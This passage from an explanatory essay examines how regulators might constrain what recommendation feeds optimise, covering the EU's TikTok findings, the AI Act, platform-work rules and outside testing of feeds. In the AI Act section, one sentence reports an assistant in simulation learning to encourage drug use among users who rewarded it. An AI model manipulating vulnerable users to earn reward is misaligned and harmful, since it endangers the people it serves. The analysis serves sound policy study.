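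An example with invented numbers shows how both complaints could be true. Suppose a feed scores each topic by the average number of seconds a person watches, and shows the topic with the highest score. Weight-loss videos score 40 and comedy scores 25. The person presses "not interested" on a weight-loss video, which takes 20 points off that topic. Its score falls to 20, so the feed shows comedy instead. If the deduction halves each day, it is 10 the next day, and weight loss returns to the top with a score of 30. The person's explicit request has changed the feed for only one day.

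The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time to choose recommendations, make controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. According to Stokel-Walker, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, 6% of which would be about $11 billion.

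TikTok also rejected the November findings, calling the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and saying it gives users direct control over what they see, in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). None of the three sets of findings is final, and TikTok can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing before any decision. The Commission is also investigating possible rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

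### What TikTok's own assessment measured

TikTok had already acknowledged in its 2025 risk report, which Isola examines, that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may affect well-being even when every video follows the rules. The company calls such material "Concentrated Content". Its main remedy is a set of "dispersion" models, which are supposed to avoid showing a series of similar videos on sensitive themes.

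The report rates "Online Engagement Risks" as a single category, which also includes dangerous challenges and social comparison. TikTok rates the category as medium-high risk before its safeguards and medium after them. Isola objects that nobody can work out from these ratings how likely the feed is to lead someone into a harmful sequence, or how much repetition the dispersion models allow.

A more basic fault in the evidence behind the lower rating is that TikTok cites its removal of videos that broke its policies on self-harm and dangerous challenges, while dispersion deals with permitted videos. The company could remove every forbidden video within a minute and still show a lonely teenager twenty permitted videos about loneliness in a row. Isola adds that TikTok measures its user controls by how many people adopt them, which doesn't show that they work.

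The law is meant to deal with proxy problems, but these are proxy problems in its own paperwork. Companies can easily count removals, but to measure harmful repetition they must decide which videos belong together and track what each person sees. Isola proposes judging a safeguard by how often, and for how long, people receive recommendations that are harmful because they are repeated. That is a much better measure, but it could also fail once it became a target. If a regulator allowed no more than two videos in ten on any one theme, a platform could classify weight loss, gym routines and "what I eat in a day" as three themes and show two of each, six in total.

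### Limits on the objective itself

A rule against using viewing time would go further than a duty to study harm, because it would restrict what the system may learn from. Martin reports that the Commission's draft KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would similarly prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision.

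The word "solely" may matter, because a platform could stop relying solely on engagement without changing its feed. In the earlier comparison of a prank clip and a news clip, adding star ratings to the ranking with a small weight left the prank on top. The rule would need to specify how much the other signals must count, or what effect they must have.

A requirement to remove viewing time from the objective altogether would be harder to evade, but a company could still do it. Likes and comments would remain in the objective, and the Commission says that liking also leads people into rabbit holes. The company might also keep choosing between versions of the feed by how long people stay. A limit on the objective therefore has to cover the measures a company uses to decide which version to release.

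Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the system has this effect without aiming for it. The Act also bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation.

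This ban would plausibly cover an assistant that learned to encourage drug use among the few users who rewarded it, as one did in simulation. But a lawyer could dispute whether a technique is "purposefully" manipulative if it emerged from training and nobody chose it. The listed vulnerabilities also don't include being easily persuaded. The ban looks less useful against feeds, because a regulator would have to prove both a material distortion and significant harm, and the measured effects of feeds on any one person are mostly small.

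The EU's Digital Markets Act is narrower. It forbids the most powerful platforms to favour their own products in rankings. Franck and Peitz note that the Act protects certain choices and access rights against the power to recommend, but does not regulate that power as such. A ban on one motive is easier to define than a general duty to recommend well. But the booking site could still put its owner's hotels first by preferring some feature they happen to have, which is why the Act's rules against circumvention matter.

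China's 2022 rules contain the broadest limits. They forbid recommendation models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and unreasonable price differences based on customers' habits. Many services must register their algorithms with the authorities. The rules also require services to promote mainstream values and spread "positive energy", so the state sets some of the feeds' objectives.

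In the United States, courts have so far done more than national legislation to make companies pay for harmful design. The 2026 verdict that found Meta and YouTube negligent awarded $6 million, which is trivial for companies of their size, but a thousand such awards would cost $6 billion. Such liability gives a company a financial reason to look for harms that its reward omits, though it doesn't dictate what the company optimises. Settlements can also require changes in design. EU officials told Martin that their case went deeper into the recommender than TikTok's recent settlement in Alabama.

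### Rules for platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive applies to companies that assign jobs through an app. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Companies must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, what the main parameters of those systems are, and the relative importance of each. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The directive also bars companies from processing data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, and from collecting data while workers aren't offering or doing work.

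These rules would help a driver find out why one person gets better jobs than another. They don't require a company to give any weight to reducing drivers' waiting time when it designs its system. A platform could truthfully list distance, traffic and the risk of a cancellation as its main parameters while training its matching system to maximise total fares. The directive does prohibit automated systems that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. This ban might apply to a bonus scheme that keeps exhausted drivers on the road.

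The directive's rules on employment status may have more effect on what the systems optimise. They require countries to presume that someone is an employee if the facts indicate that the platform controls their work, unless the platform can prove otherwise. Depending on national law, this could entitle people to pay while they wait. In the earlier example of two plans for an evening, one earned the company £10 more but added 15 hours of unpaid waiting. If the company had to pay £10 for each of those hours, that plan would leave it £140 worse off than the other. The company would then have good reason to reduce waiting, even if no regulator inspected its algorithm.

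The directive does not cover the UK drivers whose pay the Oxford researchers studied. China's 2022 rules address similar issues on its own platforms, requiring them to protect workers' pay and rest when designing systems that allocate orders and set working hours.

### Can anyone check an objective from outside?

A regulator can learn a lot about how a feed behaves without seeing its code. Suppose an investigator watches the same videos for the same length of time on two accounts, but on one of them also presses "not interested" on every weight-loss video. If, after a week, these videos make up 28% of that account's feed and 30% of the other's, the button has very little effect. Repeating the test with many pairs of accounts would rule out chance.

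The Commission's investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and studied some 20,000 videos, with advice from specialists in mental health and system design. One official told Martin that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". The Commission keeps its specific methods secret so that platforms can't game them. This is a sensible precaution, since Volkswagen once sold diesel cars that detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. But secrecy also makes it difficult for independent researchers to judge how good the tests are.

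Behaviour is only indirect evidence of an objective. Franck and Peitz call the distance between the two an "inferential gap". Suppose a feed ranks clips by minutes + w × predicted stars. An investigator who sees it put the prank (6 minutes, 2 stars) above the news clip (2 minutes, 5 stars) can tell that w is below 1.33, but not whether the company gives satisfaction any weight. If the feed also puts a documentary (4 minutes, 5 stars) above a comedy clip (5 minutes, 3 stars), w must be above 0.5. More comparisons would narrow the range further. However, the calculation uses the company's predictions of minutes and stars for that viewer, which outsiders don't have.

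Even the exact value of w would not show what the company wants. It may care about satisfied viewers, or it may have found that satisfied viewers see more advertisements in the long run. A regulator would have to know which is true to enforce a ban on a motive, but not to enforce a rule about effects.

The best evidence of a company's priorities is probably in its records of its own experiments. Companies test their feeds constantly, and sometimes a new version raises viewing but lowers satisfaction, or the reverse. Suppose a company faced 40 such conflicts in a year and released the version with more viewing in 36 of them. A regulator could infer the company's priorities from those choices, just as platforms infer what users want from their behaviour. The choices would be more reliable evidence than a mission statement, and the regulator could check them without understanding the neural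 network.

Such records can also show what a company knew about harm. Martin describes a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. According to the report, TikTok made design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The control group included Chase Nasca, who died by suicide at 16 in February 2022. Before his death he had watched one video after another about sadness and suicide. One death can't show what the feed caused, but a control group of that size should have given TikTok much better evidence about its safeguards than the removal figures in its risk report.

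Article 40 of the DSA gives outside researchers a legal route to some of this material. It lets them obtain data from very large platforms to study systemic risks and assess the measures against them, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. But in October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access to public data, according to Bot Mutiny. Without such access, people have to rely on the company's account or the regulator's, and in the TikTok case these contradict each other.

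### Free expression, cost and lost usefulness

Choosing what to show people can be a form of speech, as it is for a newspaper editor. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts according to its own standards, so the Constitution limits how far a state may interfere. The majority did not decide whether the same applies to feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour. A company that describes its feed as a neutral reflection of what people watch may therefore weaken its claim that the feed is its own speech.

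Some of the EU's demands raise the question more sharply than others. EU officials stressed that the TikTok case was not about removing content, and a rule against using viewing time would apply equally to videos about depression, football and cooking. A dispersion requirement is different because someone has to decide which themes are risky. A grieving person may find comfort in a stream of videos by others who have lost someone, and a limit on sad videos would break up that stream. China's rules show what can happen when a government can decide what feeds should promote, although the DSA gives the Commission nothing like that power.

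Compliance is a heavier burden for small companies. A Reward Report is a modest expense for Meta, but it could take up much of an engineer's time at a firm with five employees. The DSA addresses this by reserving its heaviest duties for the largest platforms. For those platforms, the viewing lost by giving up a signal could cost far more than the paperwork. YouTube engineers thought a 0.07% gain in watch time was worth reporting, so a company will not readily give up a signal that may be worth many times that.

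Users could also be worse off if feeds stopped using viewing time. Someone who presses a button on one video in fifty gives a feed two explicit signals per hundred videos, but a hundred viewing times. With only the explicit signals, the feed would take much longer to start recommending woodwork videos to a new user who likes them. It might also recommend more of what is generally popular, which would make it harder for people with unusual tastes to find videos they like and for unknown video makers to find an audience.

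A narrower rule could avoid much of this loss by requiring feeds to let "not interested" override viewing time for as long as the person wants. Feeds could still use viewing time to recommend woodwork videos. Regulators would not have to choose which subjects are harmful, and they could test compliance by comparing pairs of accounts. But the rule would protect only people who press the button, and someone who can't stop watching weight-loss videos may never do so.
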